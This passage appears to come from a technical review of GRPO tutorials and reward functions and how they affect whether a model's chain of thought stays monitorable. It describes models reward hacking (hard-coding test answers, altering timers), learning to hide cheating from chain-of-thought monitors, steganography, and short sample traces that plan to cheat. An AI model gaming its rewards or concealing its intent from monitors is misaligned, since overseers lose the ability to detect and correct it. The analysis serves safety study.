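Hugging Face's account overstates the effect of the examples, because the small model in DeepSeek's test had learned from curated traces and still drifted without the reward. A student who followed that account and trained only for correctness might see the same drift and not know why.

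Because the reward is missing, its downside is missing too. The table also uses the AIME scores from the January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper, which give R1 a much larger lead over R1-Zero than the expanded version does. These scores, shown beside the comments on readability, could lead readers to think that clearer reasoning was also much better.

Hugging Face correctly explains that GRPO can use almost any function or model to score an answer. It suggests checking whether the final answer is correct, whether the output has the right tags, and whether the reasoning matches the answer. Unlike the first two checks, the last requires a grader to read and interpret the chain of thought. DeepSeek did not use this kind of check for R1-Zero.

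The effect of such a check on monitorability is hard to predict because it would depend on the grader's instructions, which the chapter doesn't discuss. Suppose a model writes that it will hard-code the expected result, and then does so. Its reasoning matches its answer, so the check could give it full marks. If the model instead described a real algorithm and then submitted hard-coded results, the check should lower its reward. In principle, this could encourage the model to describe its hacks accurately. But a grader that also penalized admissions of cheating would create the pressure that led OpenAI's model to stop mentioning its cheating.

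The chapter is also too reassuring when it calls the penalty for moving away from a reference model a "safety net" that keeps the model from forgetting what it already knows. Its pseudocode resets the reference to the current model at the start of every training iteration, so the penalty limits how far the model can move in one iteration but not over the whole run. DeepSeek's set-up had the same weakness in a milder form, because it updated the reference less often.

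The chapter also gives students little reason to question the reasoning traces. It describes R1-Zero's "aha moment" as a form of self-correction and invites students to watch a model's "thought process" in a chat window. DeepSeek's later warning about unwarranted trust would be useful here.

Hugging Face gives a general warning about reward hacking in a list of limitations, saying that poorly designed rewards can cause unintended behaviour. The version available in November 2025 didn't mention chain-of-thought monitors or that a model might learn to hide a hack.

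### Courses that cover reward hacking in more detail

*Reward hacking*, a set of slides from a 2025 course on trustworthy AI, gives a much more specific warning about reward hacking but doesn't explain how training hides it. Its section on RLVR includes an example headed "RLVR made Claude love 'try-except'". A try-except block catches an error so that a program can continue. It is useful when a programmer expects a particular error, but a model can also use it to conceal that its code doesn't work.

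Other slides cover hacking in a chess engine and attempts by o1 to hack the system that ran its tasks. These examples make the problem much easier to recognise than Hugging Face's single sentence about poorly designed rewards. A reader who had seen them would know to inspect a model's code as well as its test results, because a try-except block is visible there even if the model never explains why it added it.

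The slides' reference list includes a link to OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring*, which recommends against strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. Students who follow the link will find the warning about models hiding their intent. The list also includes Weng's November 2024 essay on reward hacking, which predates both R1 and OpenAI's experiment.

Other courses introduce monitoring through their reading lists. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, includes Korbak and colleagues' paper in the fifth week of its course, alongside readings on supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge and on limiting the harm from a model that tries to evade control. Its students are more likely to learn why developers should protect the chain of thought, but someone looking for instructions on running GRPO would have little reason to look there.

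### Guides and essays that warn about hiding

Lilian Weng's *Why We Think*, which reviews ways of giving models more computation before they answer, comes closest to both explaining reasoning models and giving a specific warning. She published it on 1 May 2025 on Lil'Log, the blog where she has posted her learning notes since 2017. This was less than two months after OpenAI's experiment, so a general technical guide could already take account of the result.

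An adapted copy of *Why We Think*, published to demonstrate a template for research articles, ends with a section on whether optimizing the chain of thought is good or bad. The section covers using a monitor to filter finished solutions, then including the monitor's verdict in the reward. It warns that including the verdict could teach the model to satisfy the monitor without reasoning more faithfully, and calls this "monitor hacking".

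This warning is missing from the RLHF Book's reasoning chapter and from Hugging Face's course. The adapted copy presents the problem as something that could happen, although OpenAI had already observed it. It also leaves open how developers should balance outcome rewards with supervision of the reasoning, which is closer to the view of Korbak and colleagues than to a complete ban.

The same copy explains why reasoning that nobody has directly rewarded might be valuable. In some experiments, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Reasoning models such as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it more reliably than the non-reasoning models tested.

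This difference may come from how the models are rewarded. In RLHF, people choose answers that seem better or more pleasing, which doesn't particularly reward a model for disclosing that a hint influenced it. Reasoning models are trained more directly to reach correct answers. But the models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison can't show that the rewards are the cause. A model that discloses its influences more reliably than another may still not always do so.

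The copy draws a questionable conclusion about readability from a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues, which tested whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carries hidden useful information. Paraphrasing the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, and the copy concludes that the gains from reasoning don't depend on text that people can read. But if the useful information had been hidden in unusual wording, paraphrasing should have removed it and lowered accuracy. The result is better evidence that the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text, at least for the models and questions tested.

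Zvi Mowshowitz gives a much stricter warning in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on OpenAI's result. He says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that process. Otherwise, he argues, they will teach the model to obscure its thinking and lose their ability to tell when it misbehaves.

Mowshowitz's rule is easy to remember, and it would have ruled out the penalty in OpenAI's experiment. But it covers more than the evidence supports and is stricter than OpenAI's advice. Taken literally, it would also forbid rewarding a model for reasoning in English, which OpenAI did not test. Mowshowitz then advises developers to use the optimization pressure from their inspection technique "wisely", which suggests he may allow some exceptions.

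Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* starts from the readability problem. He compares the strange language of some reasoning models, which he calls "Thinkish", to Llanito, a mixture of Spanish and English spoken in Gibraltar. Llanito speakers can take the most suitable word from either language, but outsiders find the result harder to follow. He suggests that a model similarly seems to choose whichever token works best.

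The comparison makes language mixing easy to understand, but Li and colleagues' experiments give only weak evidence that models benefit from it. Llanito is also a poor example of secrecy, because anyone who speaks both languages can understand it.

The table compares the three teaching guides with the part of Weng's essay on optimization pressure. "None" means the listed version or chapters contain no such statement.

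| Guide and version | Language problem | Remedy and reason | Cost of the remedy | Rewards based on the reasoning | General warning about reward hacking | Warning about hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Book, chapters 7 and 14–17, August 2026 | Language switching | Language reward, for user experience | None | Language reward | Yes, at length | None |
| Lambert, lecture slides, 2026 | Language switching | Language reward, to prevent switching | None | Language reward | Describes it mainly as a problem of RLHF | None |
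| Hugging Face, November 2025 | "Readability issues" | Selected examples, for readability and quality | None | Check that the reasoning matches the answer | Yes, briefly | None |
| *Why We Think*, adapted copy, section on optimization pressure | None | None | None | Monitor's verdict, discussed as a risk | Yes | Yes |

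## What do hands-on tutorials reward, and do they warn?

Anyone who runs a tutorial's code unchanged trains a model on the tutorial's reward functions. Most of these functions check only the final answer and the tags, so they put no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning. Others depend on the output's length or language, or on phrases that make the reasoning look well organised. Unsloth, which makes software for training models on modest hardware, has a page about reward hacking. The page covers cheating that shows up in a model's code, but not the possibility that the model's reasoning will stop revealing such cheating.

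A simple question is enough to compare the functions. If four boxes hold 12 pencils each and someone takes out five, how many are left? A good output would calculate 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 5 = 43, then answer 43.

### Answers and tags

*Granular Format Rewards for Eliciting Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Small Language Models* (Brown, 2025) presents a short script for running GRPO, published five days after DeepSeek released R1. The script trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and sums the scores from five reward functions. A correct answer earns 2.0, and an answer made up only of digits earns 0.5. Two functions check for the right sequence of tags, one strictly and one loosely, and give 0.5 each. The last gives up to 0.5 for using each tag exactly once.

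These are the scores for four possible outputs. In outputs with tags, each tag is on its own line and a line break follows the last one.

| Output | Correct answer | Digits only | Three tag checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, answer 43 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Three dots instead of reasoning, answer 43 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| The number 43 and nothing else | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
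| Correct tags, answer 44 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Good reasoning raises the model's reward only if it helps the model reach the right answer. When the script finds no answer tag, it treats the whole output as the answer, so the bare number earns 2.5. An output that reasons correctly in ordinary sentences but leaves out the tags scores 0, because the script compares all of its text with "43". Once the model learns to use the tags, the same reasoning earns 4.0.

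A rising reward can therefore reflect better formatting more than better arithmetic, and comments under Brown's script suggest this happens. One user trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured 73.24% on GSM8K, almost the same as Qwen's published score for the model before this training. The model had struggled with the required format at first, but after training it followed the format almost perfectly. The same user questioned another commenter's improvement from 41.6% to about 51% with a smaller model, because Qwen had reported 49.6% for the instruction-tuned version. These are informal reports, but Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide* also mentions GRPO's "default tendency to just learn formatting" and recommends some fine-tuning first to avoid it.

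Another commenter saw a boxed placeholder answer appear in more and more outputs, although no reward function rewarded it, and suspected that the pattern came from Qwen's pretraining data. If so, it resembles the language drift described earlier.

*Mini-R1* (Schmid, 2025), published on 30 January, is a similar tutorial that trains a 3-billion-parameter model on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. One reward function checks the tags, and the other checks that the equation in the answer uses every number exactly once and gives the right result. Schmid tests both functions on sample outputs before training, and a sample whose reasoning is just three dots gets full marks from both.

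Schmid's equation check is harder to satisfy by luck than a check on a single number, because the answer has to contain the whole calculation. But the reasoning before the answer can still be wrong. In one successful sample he prints, the model has to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It tries 55 + 39 − 16, adds wrongly, gets 68 and rejects the attempt as too low. It then tries 55 − 16 + 39, the same sum in a different order, and gets 78. The earlier mistake doesn't reduce the reward, because the final equation is right.

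TRL, Hugging Face's training library, includes a similar tag check. In the example in a copy of the documentation on Mintlify, the words "Reasoning here." between the tags are enough for a full score. An exercise in Hugging Face's course describes its reward functions as encouraging "different aspects of good reasoning" and gives whole-number answers and strict formatting as examples. Neither function depends on how the model reasoned, though a student could easily conclude that a high score means the model is reasoning well.

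Schmid noticed the reasoning change during his run. After about 100 steps, the model solved 25% of the puzzles and reasoned in sentences. By step 200, it solved about 40% and had begun listing combinations of numbers one after another, much as a program would. It kept this style until step 450, when it solved half the puzzles.

Schmid suggests several possible explanations, including that the model was reward hacking, and says a condition on the ratio of numbers to words could force it to use words. But the model was still solving the puzzles as intended, and the lists he prints are easy to follow. A word condition would also be easy to satisfy with filler. For example, "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 5 = 43" contains six numbers and one word. Adding "Let me think about this carefully" would contribute six more words without any more reasoning.

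### Length, sometimes by accident

Brown's tag-counting function also makes two deductions of 0.001 each for every character after the closing answer tag and its line break, apparently to stop the model from writing more after its answer. If the output ends at the closing tag without a final line break, one of the deductions unintentionally applies to every character in the output, including the reasoning. A 1,000-character output then gets about −0.5 from this function instead of 0.5.

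The strict tag check also gives no reward without the final line break. Under these conditions, a correct output scores about 3.3 in total if it is 200 characters long, but only about 1.0 if it is 2,500 characters long. A wrong output of 200 characters scores 1.3, so the model would earn more reward for a short wrong answer than for a long correct one. The script's limit of 786 tokens leaves room for an output of about 2,500 characters.

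Adding one line break removes the penalty, so the model may soon learn to do this. Until then, a function that appears to count tags also pushes the model towards shorter reasoning. If every output in a group is correct and ends at the tag, length alone determines which outputs GRPO makes more probable.

An earlier version of the script had a different fault. The patterns in its two tag checks could not match text containing line breaks, so reasoning that ran over several lines would have failed both checks even with perfect tags. A user pointed this out in February 2025, and Brown corrected the patterns. Anyone who copied the script before the fix and didn't update it would have been rewarding the model for reasoning on a single line.

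Other libraries deliberately make length part of the reward. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, part of the TRL documentation, includes a penalty for outputs close to the length limit, with an example in which a 90-token output loses half a point. Swift's *Reward Function* lists a similar penalty among the training library's five built-in functions.

*Reward Functions Overview* documents ready-made functions from Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models. One function gives correct answers less reward as they get longer, from 1.0 down to 0.5 in the example. A model can earn more reward by cutting repetition, but also by leaving out steps that a monitor would need.

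A demonstration function from Oumi, another training library, gives the clearest example of how easily a length reward can be satisfied. The score is the negative of the distance between a response's word count and a target. With a target of five words, "I think it is 43" gets the highest possible score of 0, and so do any other five words. According to comments in the code, such functions are toys and most users should write their own.

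### Language detectors

Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, a guide to the updated version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025, clearly explains that reasoning models often mix English with the target language in their traces. As a remedy, it offers a notebook that uses GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter distilled model with a language reward. The example language is Indonesian, but readers can substitute another.

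Unsloth reports that the reward increases the rate of responses in the desired language "by more than 40%". It doesn't give the starting rate, so the figure could describe a rise from 50% to 70% or from 50% to 90%. It also doesn't give accuracy before and after training or mention the small performance loss that DeepSeek reported.

The cloud computing company YottaLabs adapted the notebook for its own machines and published more of the scoring. In YottaLabs' *Fine-tune a Reasoning Model to Think in Target Language with Unsloth*, an exact answer earns 5.0 points and a numerical check adds up to 3.5. The model gets another 5.0 if the program langid identifies the reasoning as Indonesian. With the same formatting, a correct answer reasoned in English scores 3.5 points more than a wrong one reasoned in Indonesian, or less if the wrong answer is close enough for partial credit. Those two outputs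 would have received equal scores under DeepSeek's recipe.

A detector that chooses one language for the whole trace can miss mixing. For example, a model might reason about the pencil question by writing "Pertama, kita hitung 4 × 12 = 48. Then subtract 5. Jadi jawabannya 43." The Indonesian parts mean "First, we calculate" and "So the answer is". If langid identifies the text as Indonesian, it earns the full 5.0, although two of its seven words are English. DeepSeek's fraction would give it only 5/7, or about 0.71 out of 1. A model rewarded using the detector could do the difficult part in English and surround it with Indonesian phrases, much as researchers suspected M-Thinker of doing with Thai.

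YottaLabs also prompts the model to reason in Indonesian, and argues that neither the prompt nor the reward is enough alone. The tutorial then has readers check the language of the reasoning on 20 problems, with and without the trained weights. Checking 20 problems is better than looking at one example, but each trace still changes the result by five percentage points. The check measures only language, so a reader could finish the tutorial without learning whether the model had become worse at mathematics.

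### Rewards for looking methodical

Some libraries reward visible reasoning steps. Fireworks AI offers a function to "encourage step-by-step reasoning" and sets the minimum at three steps in its example. The *maxent_grpo.rewards* documentation for maxent-grpo, another GRPO library, lists a function that rewards "explicit step-by-step structure in natural language". Twinkle's *OlympiadBench Reward* describes a "quality" reward for mathematics problems, based on suitable length and the detection of step-by-step patterns.

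The Fireworks AI overview shows readers how to call the function but not how it recognises a step. A simple way would be to count markers such as "First", "Next" and "Step 1", give a third of a point for each, and stop at 1. Such a function would score the pencil reasoning like this:

| Reasoning | Markers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 5 = 43. | 0 | 0 |
| First, 4 × 12 = 48. Next, 48 − 5 = 43. Finally, the answer is 43. | 3 | 1 |
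| First, 4 × 12 = 50. Next, 50 − 7 = 43. Finally, the answer is 43. | 3 | 1 |

The second version contains the same two calculations as the first, and the third contains two mistakes that cancel out. All three give the right answer, so the markers would determine which of them GRPO reinforced. Training could then produce traces that look more careful than they are. A plan to cheat could also receive the full score if the model wrote it in three steps.

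Repetition penalties depend on wording too. Fireworks AI's example sets the maximum penalty at 0.5 and looks at sequences of three words. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of sequences that repeat an earlier one, and each number or symbol counts as a word. Then "48 − 5 = 43 so 48 − 5 = 43" contains nine sequences, three of which are repeats, so the penalty is about 0.17. This would discourage a model from repeating itself needlessly, but also from redoing a calculation to check it.

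Adding reward functions doesn't necessarily make a model better at solving problems. *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, compared three reward structures of increasing complexity on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest, which rewarded only accuracy and format, did best, with 48.4% on GSM8K. A test of one small model on one set of easy problems isn't conclusive, but the result gives beginners following a tutorial a good reason to start with fewer reward functions.

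Orchestra Research's *GRPO/RL Training with TRL*, a set of instructions that users can install in an AI agent, recommends "rewarding chain-of-thought patterns". If a user asks the agent to set up a training run, it might therefore include such a reward without the user choosing it or reading the code.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads the output and scores it, so it can respond to far more than a pattern-matching check can. Unsloth's main guide says that a reward function can penalise "poor readability" as well as wrong answers, and suggests using a model such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 to assess outputs. Its sample instruction is "If the answer sounds too robotic, deduct 3 points."

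The same advice appears in Unsloth's *Tutorial*, a step-by-step lesson for beginners that uses Brown's five functions by default. If a reader adds the judge to these functions, the reward for a correct but robotic output drops from 4.0 to 1.0, which is less than the 2.0 that a natural-sounding output with the wrong answer still receives.

The sample instruction mentions only the answer, but Unsloth tells readers to give the judge their "generations", which normally include the reasoning. The judge might then mark down a stiff or repetitive chain of thought, or one that admits to a shortcut. Readers who follow the tutorial would expose reasoning to a grader, as Anthropic and OpenAI did by mistake.

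Readers could avoid this by deleting everything up to the end of the reasoning before they call the judge. TRL already has an accuracy function that works this way. In an example in Hugging Face's documentation, it scores only the answer after the closing tag. With a style judge, the same step would limit direct training pressure to the answer, which is the part users read, although training the answer can still affect the reasoning indirectly.

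*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning LLMs With GRPO*, a video course from DeepLearning.AI, places its lesson on reward hacking directly after the one on language-model judges. The order makes sense because a judge is usually easier to exploit than an exact comparison with a known answer, such as 43.

### Warnings about reward hacking

Unsloth's *RL Reward Hacking* gives practical advice for a task in which a model writes faster code for multiplying matrices. Unsloth saw the model change the timing function so that it reported zero time, store earlier results, and call existing fast libraries instead of writing its own code. The page explains how to block each of these by checking what the program imports, clearing stored results between measurements, and preventing the program from reaching the variables it would need to cheat.

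These remedies change the task or the checking program, not the chain of thought, so they create no incentive to write innocent-looking reasoning. Unsloth doesn't suggest reading the reasoning to find hacks. It answers "Yes!" to whether developers can counter reward hacking, which is reasonable for the hacks it lists but could mislead readers about hacks nobody has found yet.

KubeDojo's free course module *Reasoning-Model RL* also aims to teach readers to diagnose reward hacking and to identify models that exploit length rewards or learn the quirks of a particular checker.

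Weak tests can reward a program that doesn't solve the problem, even without a deliberate hack. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a project to reproduce R1 with open code and data, offers a reward equal to the share of test cases that a model's program passes. On a yes-or-no problem where six of ten tests expect "yes", a program that always prints "yes" would score 0.6. Hugging Face recommends running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the reader's computer but doesn't make the tests harder to exploit.

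The most prominent warning about rewards in Hugging Face's training instructions is that the format reward may fail to find the opening "think" tag in the output of the distilled DeepSeek models, because the prompt supplies that tag. Schmid adds the tag back before checking the format. Otherwise, a model could follow the format correctly and receive no reward for it.

The project's plan also includes repeating R1-Zero's training but doesn't tell readers to expect unreadable traces.

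### The five questions

"None" in the table means that the tutorial's instructions and discussion contain no such statement.

| Tutorial and date | Language mixing | Remedy and reason | Cost of the remedy | Rewards that depend on the reasoning | Warning about hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, January 2025 | None | None | None | Length, by accident | None |
| Schmid, January 2025 | None | Possible word condition, to bring back verbal reasoning | None | Tags only | None |
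| Hugging Face, Open R1 training instructions, May 2025 | None | None | None | Tags only | None |
| Unsloth, R1-0528 guide, mid-2025 | Yes | Language reward, for consistency | None | Language | None |
| YottaLabs, mid-2025 or later | None | Prompt and language reward, to control the reasoning language | None | Language | None |
| Unsloth, main guide, mid-2025 or later | None | Penalty for poor readability, without details | None | Possible style judge | None |
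| Fireworks AI, April 2025 or later | None | Language reward, to keep the response in one language | None | Steps, language, length, repetition | None |

Brown and Schmid published before OpenAI's March 2025 experiment, so they couldn't have mentioned it. Schmid says little is known about DeepSeek's reward functions, although the January paper had already described the language reward. The other tutorials came later. The Fireworks AI overview is undated, but it includes a reward for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was released at the end of April 2025. Unsloth's main guide refers to a workshop at a 2025 conference.

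The earliest two tutorials can be excused for reasons besides their date. Neither includes a monitor that the model could mislead, and their tasks give the model little to hide. A small model that solves school arithmetic or number puzzles can exploit a badly written tag check, but its reasoning is unlikely to contain a harmful plan. A warning about hiding would probably deserve no more than a sentence in these tutorials.

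YottaLabs' tutorial is similar. It also trains on mathematics with known answers, and its language reward doesn't penalise any particular thought. It doesn't mention the possible loss of accuracy. That omission is a more immediate problem for its readers, who will probably notice Indonesian reasoning sooner than a few extra wrong answers.

### From a small run to a larger one

Other developers have reused these functions well beyond the first small runs. Unsloth describes Brown's functions as popular and "quite effective" and uses them in several examples. AMD's *Train your own R1 reasoning model with Unsloth* adapts one of Unsloth's notebooks for the chipmaker's own processors and trains a model with 8 billion parameters. In March 2025, Whitney's *DPO, DeepSeekMath, GRPO* listed Mini-R1 and its notebook as references for a university class on language models.

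Libraries make reuse even easier, because a reader can select a reward by name without seeing how it works. maxent-grpo's *maxent_grpo.rewards.basic* includes Open R1-compatible functions for format, length and repetition. Fireworks AI's *TRL Integration Examples* shows how to convert the company's reward functions for GRPO training in TRL and how to combine several of them.

The tasks also become more complicated. Hugging Face gives commands for training across several servers, including one that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. Brown directs readers of his script to a library he is developing for multi-step tasks, such as using tools, playing games and running code. A model has more ways to cheat in these settings, so developers have more reason to monitor its reasoning.

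Developers can reuse a tag check in such a project without putting much pressure on the wording of the reasoning. A style judge is riskier because it could reward the model for leaving out statements that a monitor needs. Unsloth presents its judge as a way to "refine outputs based on quality criteria" and doesn't tell readers to remove the chain of thought before the judge scores an output.

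## Do readability and language rewards carry the same risk?

A language consistency reward and OpenAI's penalty for suspicious reasoning both depend on the text of the chain of thought, but only the penalty gave a model that cheated a higher reward for not mentioning it. A language reward is the same whether or not the model mentions cheating, as long as it uses the right language. A guide that recommends a language reward without OpenAI's warning therefore omits less than it might seem to, though it still omits something, because the reward's effect on monitoring is unknown. Guides that recommend length penalties without a warning omit more, since there is evidence that these penalties make a model harder to monitor.

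### Form, content and indirect pressure

Training can put pressure on a chain of thought in three ways. A reward for form depends on features such as language, tags or length. A reward for content depends on what the text says, for example whether it mentions a hack or contains offensive material. Indirect pressure comes from rewards on the final answer, which can change the reasoning even if the grader never reads that reasoning.

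Suppose a checker tests the Fibonacci function only on 0, 1 and 10, and a model submits the same hard-coded program three times, each after a different chain of thought. The table shows each trace's score on DeepSeek's language fraction (counting numbers as English words), its length penalty at 0.01 per word, and the result from a monitor that checks for plans to cheat.

| Chain of thought | Language reward | Length penalty | Monitor |
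|---|---|---|---|
| "The tests only check 0, 1 and 10, so I'll return 55 for everything else." | 1.0 | −0.15 | Flags it |
| "The tests only check 0, 1 and 10, donc je renvoie 55 for everything else." | 0.8 | −0.15 | Flags it |
| "Return the right value for each input." | 1.0 | −0.07 | Accepts it |

The language reward gives the open English trace and the evasive one the same score. It gives the mixed trace a lower score, but the model can recover the difference by writing "so I'll return", without hiding the plan. The length penalty favours the evasive trace because it is shorter, although nobody designed the penalty with cheating in mind.

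So a reward for form can also encourage concealment. It is more useful to ask whether leaving out the plan would raise the reward. *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, sorting rewards on the chain of thought by how they relate to the reward for the outcome. According to the summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), rewards that conflict with the outcome reward can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. Kaufmann and colleagues found this on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

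OpenAI's experiment is a clear case of conflict, because the tests rewarded a hack and the monitor penalised the reasoning that led to it. Whether a language reward causes conflict can vary between training runs. The reward seems orthogonal, or unrelated, to the outcome when a model reasons equally well in the available languages, but conflicts with it when a model can solve a Ukrainian problem only by thinking in English.

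### The case that a language reward is safe

A language reward could accidentally discourage admissions if a model happened to use more foreign words when it admitted to cheating. Suppose all 16 outputs for a question pass the tests by cheating, and half of them admit it. Four of the eight admissions contain some French and score 0.8 for language, while the other 12 outputs score 1.0. Those four get an advantage of −1.73 and the rest get +0.58. The average advantage is then −0.58 for the outputs that admit cheating and +0.58 for those that don't.

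This pressure would fade as training continued, because the four admissions written entirely in English have the same advantage as the silent outputs. Once the French disappears, admitting and hiding earn the same language reward, whereas a monitor's penalty would continue to favour silence as long as any admissions remained. There is also no evidence that models use more foreign words when they admit to cheating.

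*LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, uses a reward that depends very little on the reasoning's content. An output earns 1 if its reasoning and answer are both in the language of the question, the tags and answer box are in place, and the answer is correct. Otherwise it earns 0. Unlike DeepSeek's sum, this rule doesn't reward a wrong answer in the right language. It also doesn't reward leaving a thought out, unless the omission helps meet one of the three requirements.

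A language reward may also help oversight by keeping the text legible. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes three ways a chain of thought could carry reasoning that a monitor can't follow. In linguistic drift, the model develops its own language. In steganography, it hides a message in ordinary text, perhaps through its choice of synonyms. In alien reasoning, it uses concepts that people don't have. Schulz treats DeepSeek's language reward as an example of direct training for legibility, which he says addresses drift and alien reasoning.

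That overstates what a reward that only counts words can do. It would discourage a model from switching from English to Chinese or inventing words. But Schulz also notes that OpenAI's o3 used unusual terms in non-standard ways, in effect a dialect of its own. If those terms were English words, they would receive the full language reward, as would an argument written in English that no person could understand. Schulz's category also includes a proposal to penalise steps that don't follow from earlier ones, which might do more to prevent alien reasoning but requires a grader that interprets the text.

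### How a language reward could do harm

The best-supported harm is to performance. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, aimed to let users check a model's reasoning in their own language. When the researchers forced an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in the user's language, its performance fell by an average of 2.17 points. They call this a trade of performance for legibility, but report that training improves reasoning in the user's language. Like the losses Qi and colleagues measured, this one came from forcing the language when the model answered, not during training.

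Developers have some control over how much a language reward reduces performance. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) says such a reward "requires careful design", partly because scoring each token may affect a model differently from scoring the whole sequence. It cites Magistral as a case where language consistency improved with little loss of performance, though Mistral's paper included no comparison run without the reward.

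More seriously for monitoring, the reward could separate the written reasoning from the computation that produces the answer. Under LANG's rule, a model that can solve a Telugu problem only by thinking in English earns nothing for English reasoning. It could learn to reason in Telugu, or it could work out the answer internally and write Telugu text that contributes little. M-Thinker's traces, which repeat fragments of Thai around the mathematics, look somewhat like the second case.

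Hard problems limit how far the written reasoning can separate from the computation that produces the answer. On these problems the model needs its chain of thought as working memory, so it would get the answer wrong if the text contributed nothing. The separation is more plausible on easy problems and in languages the model handles poorly. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing for it by altering a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the text may have little effect on it.

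Schulz warns that training for legibility could also encourage steganography, since a model can still hide thoughts in text that looks normal. His evidence comes mainly from experiments in which a monitor penalised particular thoughts, but one finding he cites is closer to a reward for form. Skaf and colleagues trained models against monitors that detected specific strings of text, and the models learned ways to encode their reasoning and used them beyond the penalised strings.

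A string filter and a language counter both work by simple matching. But the filter can remove the words a model needs to express a thought, so training can favor an invented code. A language reward still lets the model express any thought it can put into the target language. The experiment is therefore a warning about lists of banned words more than about language rewards. The warning applies more to language rewards when the target language lacks a convenient term, as with QwQ's use of the English word "undefined" in Chinese reasoning.

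A strict language detector can also penalize length without measuring it. If it rejects any trace containing a foreign word, and the model slips into another language once every 1,000 words on average, a 100-word trace has about a 90% chance of passing, while a 2,000-word trace has about a 14% chance. DeepSeek's fraction avoids this because the expected score is 0.999 for both traces.

The last concern is that a developer who already scores the trace for language can easily add another score for tone or safety. DeepSeek did something like this with R1, whose training began with a language reward and ended with a harmlessness model that read the reasoning. One company's use of both is weak evidence that the first led to the second. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a LessWrong post, argues that readability incentives probably have a "non-trivial influence" on how faithfully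 a chain of thought reflects the model's reasoning, and that the AI safety community has paid them little attention.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train the same model with and without a language reward and then compare how well a monitor catches its misbehaviour. DeepSeek trained a small model both ways but measured only its language consistency and benchmark scores. The SPAR project in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tested sampling temperature, penalties for moving away from a reference model, and length budgets, but it didn't set out to study a language reward.

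Such an experiment would need a task with a tempting hack and a way to count cheating that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as OpenAI's restored tests. It would also need several runs with a language reward and several without. In Zhou and Tao's experiments, changing only the random seed moved the rate of apparent cheating from 16% to 94% under one setup, so a difference that large between two single runs could be due to chance.

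Both versions would have to use the same training problems. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined earlier reports that chains of thought become easier to monitor in the first stages of RLVR. They found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, including their diversity. If a developer added translated problems along with the language reward, as Mistral did, it would be hard to tell which change had affected monitoring.

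The comparison should also control for accuracy, since a model that gets worse at a task may write reasoning that is harder to interpret for that reason alone. According to Zhou and Tao, *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for accuracy and still found that training a model against a monitor made the model less monitorable. That finding supports OpenAI's warning about penalties for content, but it is not evidence about language rewards.

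### Length penalties and rewards for structure

A length penalty encourages a model to drop anything that isn't needed for the answer, even though the penalty doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Statements of intent are often unnecessary for the answer, as are remarks that a hint in the question influenced the model.

In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, to reason more briefly, and used misleading hints to test how this affected monitoring. The models used far fewer tokens and kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The hints influenced their answers about as much as before, but the models mentioned them much less often, and a monitor became less able to detect their influence. A developer who checked only accuracy and cost would have missed this problem and judged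 the training successful.

This evidence is more direct than any for language rewards, although it comes from one family of small models and concerns hints, which are simpler than a plan to cheat on a programming task. It also agrees with OpenAI's observation that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. The SPAR project's tests of length budgets focused on whether training produced illegible text, which is a different problem because a short trace can be legible and still omit the hint.

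Short traces may also be harder for a weaker model to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of each trace and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. They call the average of these success rates across portions transfer utility. Longer traces tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models and one of the more concise, ranked eleventh on this measure.

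Guides that include length rewards therefore need a warning more than guides that include only language rewards. Fireworks AI's function, for example, can halve the reward for a correct answer because it is long. A modest penalty for text near the length limit is less worrying, because most traces are too short to be penalized.

A reward for the structure of the reasoning can fail in another way. Zhou and Tao trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write short Python programs. They based the reward on one visible test and held back other tests to measure cheating. The most common cheat was to hard-code the answer to the visible test. A model can settle on this in its first sentence, so they penalised traces that settled on the final program early. To measure this, they cut each trace short, prompted the model for its program at that point, and compared the result with its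 final program.

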